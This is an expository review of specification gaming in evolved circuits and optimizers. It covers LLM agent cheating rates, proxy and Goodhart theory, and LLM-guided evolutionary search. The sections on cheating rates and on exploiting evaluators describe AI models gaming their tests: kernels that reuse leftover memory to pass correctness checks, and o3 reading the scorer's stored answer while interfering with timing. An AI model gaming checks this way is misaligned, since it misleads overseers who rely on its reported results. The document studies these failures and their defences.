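| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest on the same scenarios, so no single rate describes language-model agents. Rates differ widely even within one developer, with Google DeepMind's models at 8.0 and 62.8 percent. Small differences between models, however, could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to that of Gemini 4 Neon. The averages also depend on which 25 scenarios Gray Swan wrote. A model that always cheats in five scenarios and never in the other 20 gets the same 20 percent average as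 one that cheats in a fifth of its runs in every scenario.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Cheating includes searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that runs the test. A second language model reviewed the records. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model may miss cases.

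AISI found that more capable models did not attempt to cheat more often, and it concludes that training methods matter a lot. Krakovna and colleagues had warned that a better algorithm might exploit a slight misspecification that a weaker one would miss. AISI's result doesn't refute that warning, because developers can train a model to avoid cheating while also making it better at finding exploits.

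Cheating rates depend on conditions as well as on the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. A rate measured in one experiment may therefore not apply even to the same model when it works in a team.

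### Why the rates do not carry over to genetic programming

These percentages are a very poor guide to how often evolved circuits game their specifications, mainly because a "run" means something different in each case. An agent's run is one attempt by a finished system, whereas a run of genetic programming scores a huge number of candidates and breeds new ones from the best.

Suppose that one candidate in a million exploits a gap in the test by chance. A cheating rate that low would hardly matter for an agent, but the run that found Campbell's filter scored about 21 million candidates. If the candidates were independent, such a run would contain 21 exploits on average, and the chance of none would be less than one in a billion. If an exploit then scored better than the honest designs, selection would spread it through the population. The rate per run could therefore be close to 100 percent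 despite the low rate per candidate.

A language model can read that something is off limits, and its training may have taught it to comply, but Vaid found that most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Genetic programming evolves trees of circuit-building instructions, which can't process written rules. The experimenters therefore have to build every prohibition into the permitted components or into the score, where a cheat that scores badly leaves few offspring.

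Agents can also use exploits that a candidate filter can't, because they often have access to files, networks and the software that scores them. GenProg's candidates could delete files because they were programs running on an ordinary computer. A candidate filter is only a list of parts and connections, so it can't delete the list of target voltages, but it can exploit errors in SPICE or conditions that the test leaves out.

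To measure how often evolved circuits game their specifications, researchers would have to choose the specifications in advance, run each one many times, test every winning circuit outside the original conditions, and publish all the results. Deciding which circuits had gamed the test would be the hardest part. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this difficulty for agents by planting known exploits in computing tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Circuit researchers could similarly plant an error in a simulator, such as a transistor that produces free power above a certain voltage, and count the runs whose winning circuit relies on it. The result would apply only to errors about as easy to find as the planted one.

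## What theory predicts about incomplete specifications

Several theoretical results bear on why one run evolves a patented circuit and another evolves a circuit that exploits a gap in its specification. Even an exact count of how often exploits occur wouldn't explain this difference. Most of the results come from research on optimization in general or on AI systems, so their assumptions need checking before anyone applies them to circuits.

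### Three nested sets

The simplest account uses three nested sets of designs: those the search can reach with its building blocks, those that also satisfy the specification, and those that also meet the intended goal. Specification gaming occurs when the search ends on a design that satisfies the specification but does not meet the goal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search can reach a million designs. Only 100 satisfy the specification, 90 of those meet the goal, and 15 of the 90 fall within the claims of a patent. The search stops at the first design that satisfies the specification.

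| Which designs are easier to reach | Gaming | Patent match | Novel valid design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 equally easy | 10% | 15% | 75% |
| Each exploit 20 times as easy as any other design | 69% | 5% | 26% |
| Each patented design 20 times as easy as any other | 3% | 78% | 19% |
| Exploits 20 times as easy, but a new test removes nine of the ten | 18% | 14% | 68% |

These percentages depend on how many designs of each kind satisfy the specification and how easily the search reaches them. A few exploits can dominate if they are easy to build, as the falling creatures were. The size of the largest set affects how long the search takes, but not the percentages.

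Experimenters have changed each of these quantities. Testing a small multiplier on every input removes all designs with faulty logic from the second set. MOJITO's library limits the first set to conventional amplifiers. When Koza's group penalized the features of Campbell's ladder filter, the search found a different filter.

The model is weak because nobody has measured the sets. The 15 percent in the first row is close to the one-in-six match rate for the newer patents, but many other combinations of numbers would give the same rate. A real search also favors acceptable designs with better scores rather than stopping at one at random, so the ranking within the second set matters whenever a run continues after its first success.

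### No free lunch

One might hope that a good enough optimizer would find sound human designs through its general quality. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no optimizer has this kind of general quality. They consider a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem, f, assigns a score to every candidate. An algorithm, a, looks at the scores so far and picks a candidate it hasn't tried. If d is the list of scores after m different candidates, then for any two algorithms

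Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over all possible problems. Averaged over every problem, all algorithms perform equally well, including random search.

For example, suppose there are three designs, A, B and C, and each can score 0 or 1. There are eight possible combinations of scores, and each is a separate problem. One algorithm tries A and then C. Another tries A, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Both find a design that scores 1 within two attempts on six of the eight problems, and so does every other algorithm.

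The proof adds one candidate at a time. Among all the problems that agree with the scores seen so far, each possible score for an untried candidate occurs equally often. The past scores therefore contain no information about where to look next.

The theorem concerns scores, so it doesn't rule out an optimizer that favors human designs, such as one that tries ladders first. But this preference would worsen its results on some problems as much as it improved them on others. A search does well only when its preferences suit its problems, which Wolpert and Macready describe as being "aligned" with them. They add that structure in a problem doesn't by itself justify choosing a particular algorithm; someone has to know the structure and build it into the search.

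Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that averaging uniformly over all problems, which seems absurd for circuits, is a mathematical tool and not a claim about the world. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if every problem in a class is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the class is closed under permutation. A class is closed under permutation if shuffling the scores among the candidates in any way gives a problem in the same class.

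Circuit problems don't meet this condition. Changing a capacitor by 1 percent usually changes a filter's output only slightly, so similar filters get similar scores. Shuffling the scores would destroy this pattern, and no ordinary filter specification would produce the shuffled scores. The search for Campbell's filter depended on the pattern, because one capacitor improved the design and later parts improved it further.

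*Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) notes that when the theorem does not apply, it follows only that some pair of algorithms will differ on some measure of performance. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) found differences in efficiency between groups of algorithms on restricted classes of very small problems. Neither result favors genetic programming or explains why a run should end in a ladder. That has to be explained by the physics of the components and the choice of building blocks. The theorem also does not address gaming, because it covers only how well an algorithm scores.

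### Omitted attributes that compete for a resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) addresses gaming more directly. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. A shared constraint, such as a budget, limits how much of everything is possible. The person gives an optimizer a proxy score that covers only some of the attributes.

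Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimization would not have settled, because the optimizer could still improve its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resource on an attribute that the score includes.

This isn't always harmful, because the gains may be worth more than the losses. The main theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving too far in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set for every u.) Some state then has the best proxy score among all those with acceptable utility. But the optimizer can still improve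 that score by reducing an omitted attribute a little more, so complete optimization must move outside the set of acceptable states.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score the system only on the first two. Limited attention keeps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100 or less. With starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, chosen here for illustration, total utility (the sum of the attributes) is 16. As the system shifts resources toward the scored attributes, utility rises to a peak of 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends near 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, with a utility of about 14, which is lower than at the start.

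Soltoggio's controller runs fit the first theorem best. Filters that remove noise also slow the controller, so protection against noise competes with a fast response. When the test had no noise, the search disabled the filters, and noise protection, which the score omitted, fell close to its minimum. It recovered once he added noise to the test and the score depended on it.

Vassilev and Miller's multiplier is another fairly good case because, as in the model, their search started from a design that already had the omitted attribute. The resulting design used fewer gates but apparently lost the modular structure that makes the conventional multiplier easy to extend.

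Other results don't fit this pattern. Most of the logic gates that Stoica's group evolved under nominal conditions still worked from −20 to 200 degrees, although the score didn't include temperature. The theorem would have predicted the narrowest possible range if heat tolerance had competed with the scored behavior, so the two apparently competed little or not at all. When an omitted attribute shares no resource with the scored behavior, optimizing the score creates no pressure to reduce or preserve it.

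Another assumption of the model is that more is always better, but engineers often need only a certain amount. In the later amplifier project, a penalty fell to zero once a circuit met the limit, so taking more from an omitted attribute no longer improved that part of the score. The unlimited loss is also unrealistic for a circuit that is tested before use, because an engineer can discard a bad design and lose only the run.

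Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies that circuit researchers have used in some form. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant. MOJITO does this loosely by allowing only sub-circuits that already have the desirable properties the specification leaves out. The other is to revise the proxy during the optimization, each time scoring the attributes that add the most utility per unit of resource. Under some further assumptions, this guarantees an improvement if each step is small. Experimenters who notice a useless design, add a limit and run the search again do something similar, but without the guarantee.

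### Naming every attribute but weighing it wrongly

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) also examines when maximizing a proxy is harmful. According to Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues' *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider too few kinds of proxy. A proxy can also take every attribute into account and still be a simplification.

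Cross and colleagues therefore study proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. If people value 2a + b and the optimizer maximizes a + 2b, it will tend to deliver too much b. The worst case depends on the designs at the frontier, where improving one attribute requires giving up some of another. They prove that for any frontier design, however little people value it, some proxy of this kind makes the optimizer choose it. The idea is to weight the attributes so that this design scores highest.

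The amplifier that drew 30 milliamperes is a mild example. Its score included supply current but gave it too little weight, so the remedy was to change the scale rather than add requirements to the specification.

In another of their models, a proxy can be wrong about just one outcome. An automatic controller at a railway junction has four settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting causes a crash. If a proxy scores the first three correctly but gives the crash a 1, it is right about three of the four settings, yet a controller that maximizes it will choose the crash. The simulator behind Feldt's landing software had the same kind of fault. A simulator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to optimize against. Cross and colleagues note that they prove only that harmful proxies exist, not that such proxies are likely.

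### When a proxy is unhackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what it would take for a proxy to be completely safe. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. For a circuit search, the counterpart of a policy is a design. Two measures J₁ and J₂ are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

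If no such pair exists, the measures are unhackable, and improving the proxy can never make the true result worse.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. In this example, omitting details is safe if together they matter no more than any single included detail.

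Their main theorem shows that if the policies include all the small variations on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true measure does or gives every policy the same score. The argument is simplest when a policy can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between the best and the worst behavior. As the weight shifts toward the best, both measures rise smoothly from bottom to top. Any other policy ties with one such mixture on the true measure and with one on the proxy. If these mixtures differ, one halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one measure and lower on the other. An unhackable proxy must therefore place every policy at the same point on the scale as the true measure does.

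This argument doesn't apply to circuits, because choosing randomly between two filters doesn't produce a third filter design. A computer also stores component values with limited precision, so a search has a finite number of designs. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. They gradually change the true measure toward one that reverses some ranking, and stop when two policies tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a minor oversight in this theorem by adding a condition that excludes a degenerate case. But the proof starts from the true measure, which an experimenter doesn't have in full.

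The circuit record contains both hackable and unhackable scores. If the goal is a correct multiplier, the number of correct truth-table rows is unhackable, because no faulty circuit can outscore a correct one. The voltage score for Campbell's filter is hackable, because it can rank a failing circuit above a passing one.

Unhackability offers limited protection because it allows a faulty design to score as high as a correct one. The faulty four-item sorting network gets full marks if the experimenter leaves out the two inputs on which it fails. Correct networks also get full marks, so the score never ranks a faulty network above a correct one and remains unhackable, but the search could return either. If the experimenter also rewards networks for using fewer comparators, the faulty network scores higher than the correct ones.

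Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict in other respects, since a reversal counts even if no search would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser standard, in which reward hacking occurs when the optimized policy does worse on the true measure than a baseline policy. The patented circuit would be a natural baseline for an evolved one. An evolved circuit that beat it on the test but did worse across the operating envelope would count as reward hacking.

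*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the idea from scores to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from their real performance. SPICE was exploitable in this sense for the two AND gates that Stoica's group loaded onto a chip. The paper finds that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies, and that even for a finite set of policies, there is no general guarantee that a useful simulator preserving the true ranking exists.

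### Goodhart's law and its varieties

Researchers often group all these failures under Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

The regressional variety comes from noise. If a measurement M equals the true quality G plus a random error, choosing the highest M also selects for errors that raise the score. For instance, when quality and error vary equally around zero, designs with a measurement of 4 have an average quality of 2. Thompson's best random circuit, whose whole score came from noise, was an extreme case. Repeating the measurement reduces this problem.

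In the extremal variety, optimization moves into a region where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Examples are transistors operating where SPICE models are inaccurate and the overflowing forces in Feldt's simulator. More measurements with the same simulator would not help, because the error would be the same each time.

The causal variety arises when an intervention breaks the link between score and goal. In one form, someone sets the metric directly without affecting the goal, much as the GenProg candidate did when it deleted the correct answers. The adversarial variety requires another agent with its own goals, so it doesn't apply to a filter, which has none.

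These categories describe how a score fails, but not how much harm to expect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the harm depends heavily on how often the gap between score and goal is very large. If extreme gaps are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors. Further optimization can then become useless (the "weak" form of the law) or harmful (the "strong" form). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, where extreme true quality is more common than extreme error and optimization remains useful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this analysis to cases where the error isn't independent of the goal.

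Nobody has measured these distributions for circuits, but the type of score plausibly matters. The score for Krcah's jumping creatures had no upper limit, and an exploit raised it to nearly ten times the earlier scores. The best possible filter score is zero, and the evolved ladder already scored 0.00781, so an exploit could gain almost nothing. But a limit on the score doesn't prevent exploits, since Feldt's programs exploited a measure on which the best possible force was zero.

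### Whether more search makes things worse

The theorem predicts that continued optimization eventually sacrifices attributes the specification omits. A direct test would be to save the best circuit from each generation and measure how its heat tolerance, power use and number of parts change as the score improves. None of the research groups working on circuits appears to have published such a test, so the evidence is indirect.

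Jones's controller gives some support for this prediction. Its main measure, the time-weighted error, always rewarded a faster response, with no threshold at which a design was good enough. Both the evolved controller and the one from Soltoggio's own search ended up at their voltage limits. But the two searches differed in more than the amount of optimization, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect.

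Limits of this kind determine how far an omitted attribute can decline, but they don't prevent the decline. In a simulation, the experimenter also has to impose them. An ideal power supply in SPICE, unlike a real one, can deliver unlimited current.

Stopping when the design was good enough probably helped with the filter. A longer ladder could have reduced the remaining error but would have used more parts, and the run already met the specification at all 101 frequencies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how to calculate a stopping point that provably avoids harm, though stopping there may give up some real improvement. The calculation requires a limit on how far the proxy can be from the true reward, and an experimenter who has forgotten about temperature has no way to calculate that limit.

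Early stopping also fails if the search finds the exploit first, as it did for Feldt. More search can even improve a design in ways that matter. Thompson's circuit, for example, didn't lose its last unwanted spikes until around generation 4,100. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general version of this compromise, which it calls Goldilocks' law: a suitable imperfect proxy can produce gains if the optimizer's capabilities are limited enough, but a sufficiently capable optimizer would cause a catastrophe with the same proxy.

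A score's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that in policy gradient, a method of training AI systems, some errors in a reward help, and a reward that ranks outputs correctly can still slow learning. Training can be drawn to mediocre outputs and stall there for an arbitrarily long time. The amplifier search stalled in this way on the plain wire, even though its score had the correct optimum, until the group added a lopsided bonus for early gain.

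### Explanations made after the fact

Most of these explanations came after the results they explain, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

| Explanation | Result it fits | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Most problems have many good solutions | One match in six for the newer patents | The result |
| Omitted attributes lose out when they compete for a resource (2021) | Disabled noise filters (2004) | The result |
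| Wrong weights are enough to mislead a search (2026) | Excess supply current (2004) | The result |
| Scores fail in extreme regions (2018) | Landing software (1997) | The result |
| Varied test conditions produce robust designs (1997) | Tone discriminator that worked on four chips (2000) | The explanation |

The no free lunch theorem is harder to classify as an advance prediction, because it appeared while Koza's group was publishing its first circuits. It implies nothing specific about those circuits.

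Thompson made the clearest successful prediction. He proposed varying the chips and conditions before anyone had shown that this would work. He based the proposal on the observation that selection can't act on conditions that never vary, and didn't need a theorem. The evolved radio, by contrast, doesn't independently test the work on unhackable proxies, because Skalse and colleagues use it as one of their opening examples.

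## Evolutionary search with language models

The searches that matched patented designs began with random designs. Koza's group may have made some designs easier to reach by its choice of building blocks, but the computer had no copy of Campbell's patent. More recently, researchers have kept the population and the scoring but let a language model write the new candidates. These models learn from enormous collections of text and code, including textbooks and published programs. Such a search can therefore easily produce many human designs from the start, so a match with one of them is much weaker evidence that the problem itself leads to that design.

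### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind described FunSearch, an early system of this kind, in *Nature* in January 2024 and followed it with AlphaEvolve in 2025. FunSearch evolves one short function at a time, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite much longer programs.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how specialists work with AlphaEvolve, describes what the user has to write. The user provides a problem statement that explains the goal in ordinary language and an initial program, usually a naive solution that works badly. The user also supplies an evaluator, code that scores any candidate and so serves as the fitness measure.

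*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the loop that follows:

1. The system draws programs from its database and instructions from a pool of prompts.
2. A language model reads them and writes a change to the code.
3. The computer compiles the new program and runs it, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, where later rounds can draw on them.

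The database needs protection against filling up with near-copies of one program. One method is to divide it into "islands" that evolve partly independently, much like the 64 groups in the Campbell run. Another method, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best in each range of lengths, so a long program can survive even if a short one scores better.

Evolutionary search with language models selects candidates much as genetic programming does, and differs mainly in how it generates new ones. Koza and Poli's toy run needed a lucky crossover to produce x² + x + 1. A language model with that formula in its problem statement would copy it. Given only a list of sample points, the model would probably try a quadratic early on, because quadratics are common in its training data.

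The problem statement also gives the user a new way to state the goal. An engineer can write that an amplifier has to work in cold weather, a requirement that a search over trees of circuit-building instructions cannot use in written form. But the statement affects only which candidates the model proposes. Selection still depends on the score, so a circuit that fails in the cold can win if the evaluator simulates only one temperature.

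### What a match is worth

The more likely a match would have been without convergence, the less it supports convergence. Suppose someone thinks a problem is as likely to force one particular design as to allow many. The percentages below are hypothetical.

| Source of variation | Chance of a match if the problem forces the design | Chance of a match if many designs would do | Probability, after a match, that the problem forces it |
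|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| Language model trained on the design | 95% | 80% | 54% |

The match raises the probability from 50 to 84 percent when the changes are random, but hardly at all when a language model proposes them, because the model would probably have proposed the familiar design in either case. Campbell's ladder, the PID controller and negative feedback all appear in many textbooks, so a model that produces one of them may be repeating its training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

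Contamination weakens the evidence from rediscovery, but it does not necessarily make the search less useful for engineering. Someone who needs a working amplifier may welcome a search biased toward established circuits, for the same reasons that McConaghy restricted MOJITO to trusted ones.

A language model can pass Koza's test by recalling the patent, so rediscovering patented designs is no longer a reliable measure of the search. Results that beat everything published are now better evidence of what the search contributes, since the model can't have copied the whole answer, although it may have combined published parts. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists data center scheduling, hardware circuit design and new mathematical constructions among AlphaEvolve's applications.

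Mathematical records are easy to check, but they don't always last. One of AlphaEvolve's first records concerned how large the set of differences between two sets of numbers can be when their set of sums is small. In May 2025, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound on the relevant exponent from about 1.145 to 1.158. Within weeks, the mathematicians Robert Gerbicz and Fan Zheng raised the bound to about 1.173. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

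Even these comparisons can be contaminated. DeepMind has published AlphaEvolve's constructions, so they could be in the training data of later models, and a later system that only matches one of them may have started from it.

### Transistor circuits that classify flowers

*Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (Uhlich, Gençer and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of search to transistor circuits. It starts from SPICEMixer, the team's own genetic algorithm, which works directly on netlists. Crossover combines two good netlists line by line, mutation combines a good netlist with a random one, and pruning merges compatible components to shrink the circuit.

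The new system, LLM-SPICEMixer, adds a language model as a fourth source of candidates. The model receives three of the best circuits so far and their scores. It writes a strategy, then gives either a complete new netlist or a list of edits. In one example, it duplicated a transistor because the highest-scoring circuit in the prompt contained a similar duplicate, and the score rose from 0.767 to 0.770. SPICE tests the candidates from all four sources.

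Uhlich and colleagues deliberately chose a task with no standard circuit, identifying the species of an iris flower from its measurements. The Iris dataset gives the length and width of the sepals and petals for 150 flowers from three species. The circuit receives these four measurements as voltages between 0 and 1.8 volts. It has one output per species, and the output with the highest voltage is its answer. The search used 90 flowers, and the researchers kept 30 for choosing among the resulting circuits and 30 for the final test.

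The reward combined two quantities:

R = ½ (A + M)

A is the share of flowers the circuit classifies correctly. M is 1 minus the average error of the output voltages, in volts. The target is 1.8 volts for the correct output and 0 for the other two. Of two equally accurate circuits, the one that separates the outputs more clearly has a higher M.

Several features of the test address faults that came up in earlier evolved circuits:

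- SPICE simulated each candidate at 17 corners. One was nominal, at 25 °C and 1.8 volts. The other 16 combined four types of manufacturing variation, supply voltages of 1.62 and 1.98 volts, and temperatures of 0 and 85 °C.
- A candidate lost 0.05 for each violation of a structural rule. One rule allowed inputs only at the transistors' control terminals, the same restriction that let the logic gates of Stoica's group drive each other.
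- Each transistor cost 0.0025, to favor small circuits.
- The test presented the flowers in three different random orders, which makes it harder for a circuit to exploit the sequence.
- Each output had to drive a small capacitor, standing in for the next stage of a larger device.
- If the simulation failed, the candidate got a reward of −1.

Each run tested 131,072 proposals, about one in seven of them from the language model. The researchers ran each method nine times. They also compared the system with GraCo ES, an earlier method that builds circuits with a neural network.

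| | GraCo ES | SPICEMixer | LLM-SPICEMixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median training reward | 0.587 | 0.747 | 0.810 |
| Best training reward | 0.626 | 0.768 | 0.855 |
| Median test reward | 0.622 | 0.742 | 0.807 |

The language model raised the median training reward by 8.4 percent and the median test reward by 8.8 percent. A difference in training reward this large would arise by chance about once in 200 times.

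The percentages depend on the baseline. A useless circuit with all three outputs stuck at 0 volts has an M of 0.4, because its average error is 1.8 ÷ 3 = 0.6 volts. If ties count as the first species, it also classifies a third of the flowers correctly, for a reward of about 0.37 before penalties. Measured from that level, the gain in training reward is about 17 percent. The methods also ran the same number of simulations but used different amounts of computing, and the language model needs powerful hardware to run. An engineer with a fixed budget might prefer to spend it on more simulations.

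The circuit with the best validation reward has 11 transistors. It correctly classified 28 of the 30 test flowers (93.3 percent) at the nominal corner, but averaged only 85.9 percent over all 17 corners. With slow transistors, a low supply voltage and a temperature of 0 °C, its accuracy fell to 76.7 percent. Testing only at the nominal corner would not have revealed this loss of accuracy. The nominal figure is itself uncertain because the test set is so small.

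The reward was an average over the corners. Using the worst corner, as industrial sizing tools do, would have penalized poor performance at any single corner more heavily. The temperature range of 0 to 85 °C is narrower than the −40 to 105 °C that Koza's group gave as an example of a real requirement. Still, this specification is much closer to an operating envelope than the ones for the patented circuits.

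The winning circuit uses only the length and width of the petals, which earlier analyses had identified as the most informative measurements. The data explain this agreement with human knowledge well enough. Ignoring the two sepal measurements also saves transistors.

Its output for the species setosa comes from a CMOS inverter, probably the most common circuit in digital electronics. Two transistors respond to petal length, one pulling the voltage up and the other pulling it down. Setosa has much shorter petals than the other two species, so a low input should give a high output, which an inverter provides.

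The language model's training data certainly included inverters, but the penalty on size would favor one anyway. The second-best circuit has the same inverter, but it also came from a run with the language model, so it doesn't show whether the training data or the task explains the choice. Inverters in circuits from the runs without the model would be better evidence that the task itself leads the search to inverters.

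### The pull of the canonical design

Uhlich and colleagues did more than ask the language model for a finished circuit. They write that a model asked directly for an unusual circuit "often reproduces the same canonical solution", even over several rounds with feedback on the circuit's performance. Koza, by contrast, valued genetic programming because he thought it could find solutions outside engineers' habits.

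They support the remark with an experiment in which the language model made all the proposals, without crossover, mutation or pruning. After 18,816 proposals, the median reward was 0.619, compared with 0.689 for the mixture of methods after the same number. The best run with the language model alone scored 0.656, lower than the worst run with the mixture, which scored 0.665.

This is good evidence that the model needs the other operators. It is only indirect evidence of repetition, because the experiment measured rewards and not how often the same circuit recurred. A model could also score badly by proposing many different bad circuits.

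Preliminary runs gave more direct evidence. The best circuits in the population often came to share one topology, with slightly different transistor sizes. The language model had produced many of these near-copies, and the search rarely recovered. The researchers therefore removed duplicate topologies before choosing examples for the prompt.

A search can also collapse this way without a language model. GraCo ES got stuck on very similar topologies, and the plain wire took over the population in some of Koza's amplifier runs. When random variation collapses, though, it is usually onto whatever the score and the building blocks happen to favor, while a language model can pull the search toward the circuit that people have written about most. If that circuit is also the patented one, the result looks like a rediscovery.

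The four best circuits that Uhlich and colleagues present have substantially different topologies, so on this task, at least, the full system didn't settle on one familiar answer. The researchers take the good performance as a sign that the method can handle new tasks. That seems fair for small circuits, but they picked a task without a famous answer, so the experiment can't show how the model behaves when one exists.

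### Programs that exploit the evaluator

AlphaEvolve and similar systems run candidates as programs, often on the same computer as the evaluator. A candidate can therefore interfere with the test instead of doing the task, as when a GenProg candidate deleted the answer files.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used a language model and evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips and do most of the arithmetic in AI. Sakana claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard software library, but outside analysts could not reproduce the gains. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company then admitted that some kernels had bypassed the correctness check through what it called "a memory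 exploit" in its evaluation code.

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for such kernels, describes how an exploit of this type can work. The evaluator first runs a trusted program and stores the correct answer in memory. It then releases that memory and runs the candidate, which allocates memory for its own answer and receives the same block. If the candidate does nothing else, the correct answer is still there, and the evaluator accepts it.

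If a kernel that does the required computation takes 1 millisecond and an empty one that does nothing takes 10 microseconds, the empty one appears to be 100 times as fast. Since the score is based on speed, selection will strongly favor the empty kernel. The size of the gain can also reveal the exploit, because a chip can only do a limited number of operations per second. Scaling Intelligence Lab therefore gives guidelines for checking whether a claimed speed makes sense.

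Sakana made its test harness stricter and revised its paper. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that existing benchmarks have exploitable loopholes and test too few conditions. They introduce a benchmark, robust-kbench, that tests kernels in more varied scenarios, and they use language models to screen out incorrect kernels before the hardware tests. They report that some of the evolved kernels still outperform PyTorch, which suggests the method had some value even though the original claim was badly inflated.

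One remedy is to vary the conditions, as Thompson did with his four chips. For the memory exploit, an evaluator could overwrite the memory with random numbers before each candidate runs, so that an empty kernel returns nonsense.

Language models can also propose exploits that random variation would almost never reach. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel. The model's code instead searched the running functions for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned it. The code also interfered with the timing.

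Such a program must locate the scoring program, identify the variable that holds the answer and return it in the right format, and none of these steps raises the score without the others. Random search is bad at this kind of problem, which is why the first filters had only one working capacitor. A language model has seen a lot of testing code and can write the whole exploit in one attempt. Developers can train models not to cheat, but the search can reach more exploits than before.

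LLM-SPICEMixer is less exposed because its candidates are only netlists, which cannot read the correct species from the evaluator's memory. The search could still exploit errors in the transistor models or conditions that the 17 corners don't cover.

### Loopholes in mathematical problems

Even in pure mathematics, where a construction either has the required property or doesn't, a search can exploit the evaluator, because the evaluator is a program that often checks the property only approximately. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to a large number of mathematical problems, reports that the system sometimes found loopholes in the setup instead of real solutions. Some arose because a condition was supposed to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the evaluator tested it only at separate points.

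A made-up case shows how far wrong this can go. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(1000πx)

equals zero at all 1,001 of these points and is negative everywhere else. It passes the test perfectly while violating the condition almost everywhere.

Making the evaluator prove the condition between the checked points works better than adding more points, because a search can move the violations into the new gaps. Suppose the function's slope is never steeper than L and the points are a distance h apart. Every x between them is then within h/2 of a checked point, so the function can't drop by more than Lh/2 from its value there. If the evaluator requires a value of at least Lh/2 at every checked point, the function can't be negative between them. This test rejects some valid functions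 that come close to zero, but every function that passes is correct.

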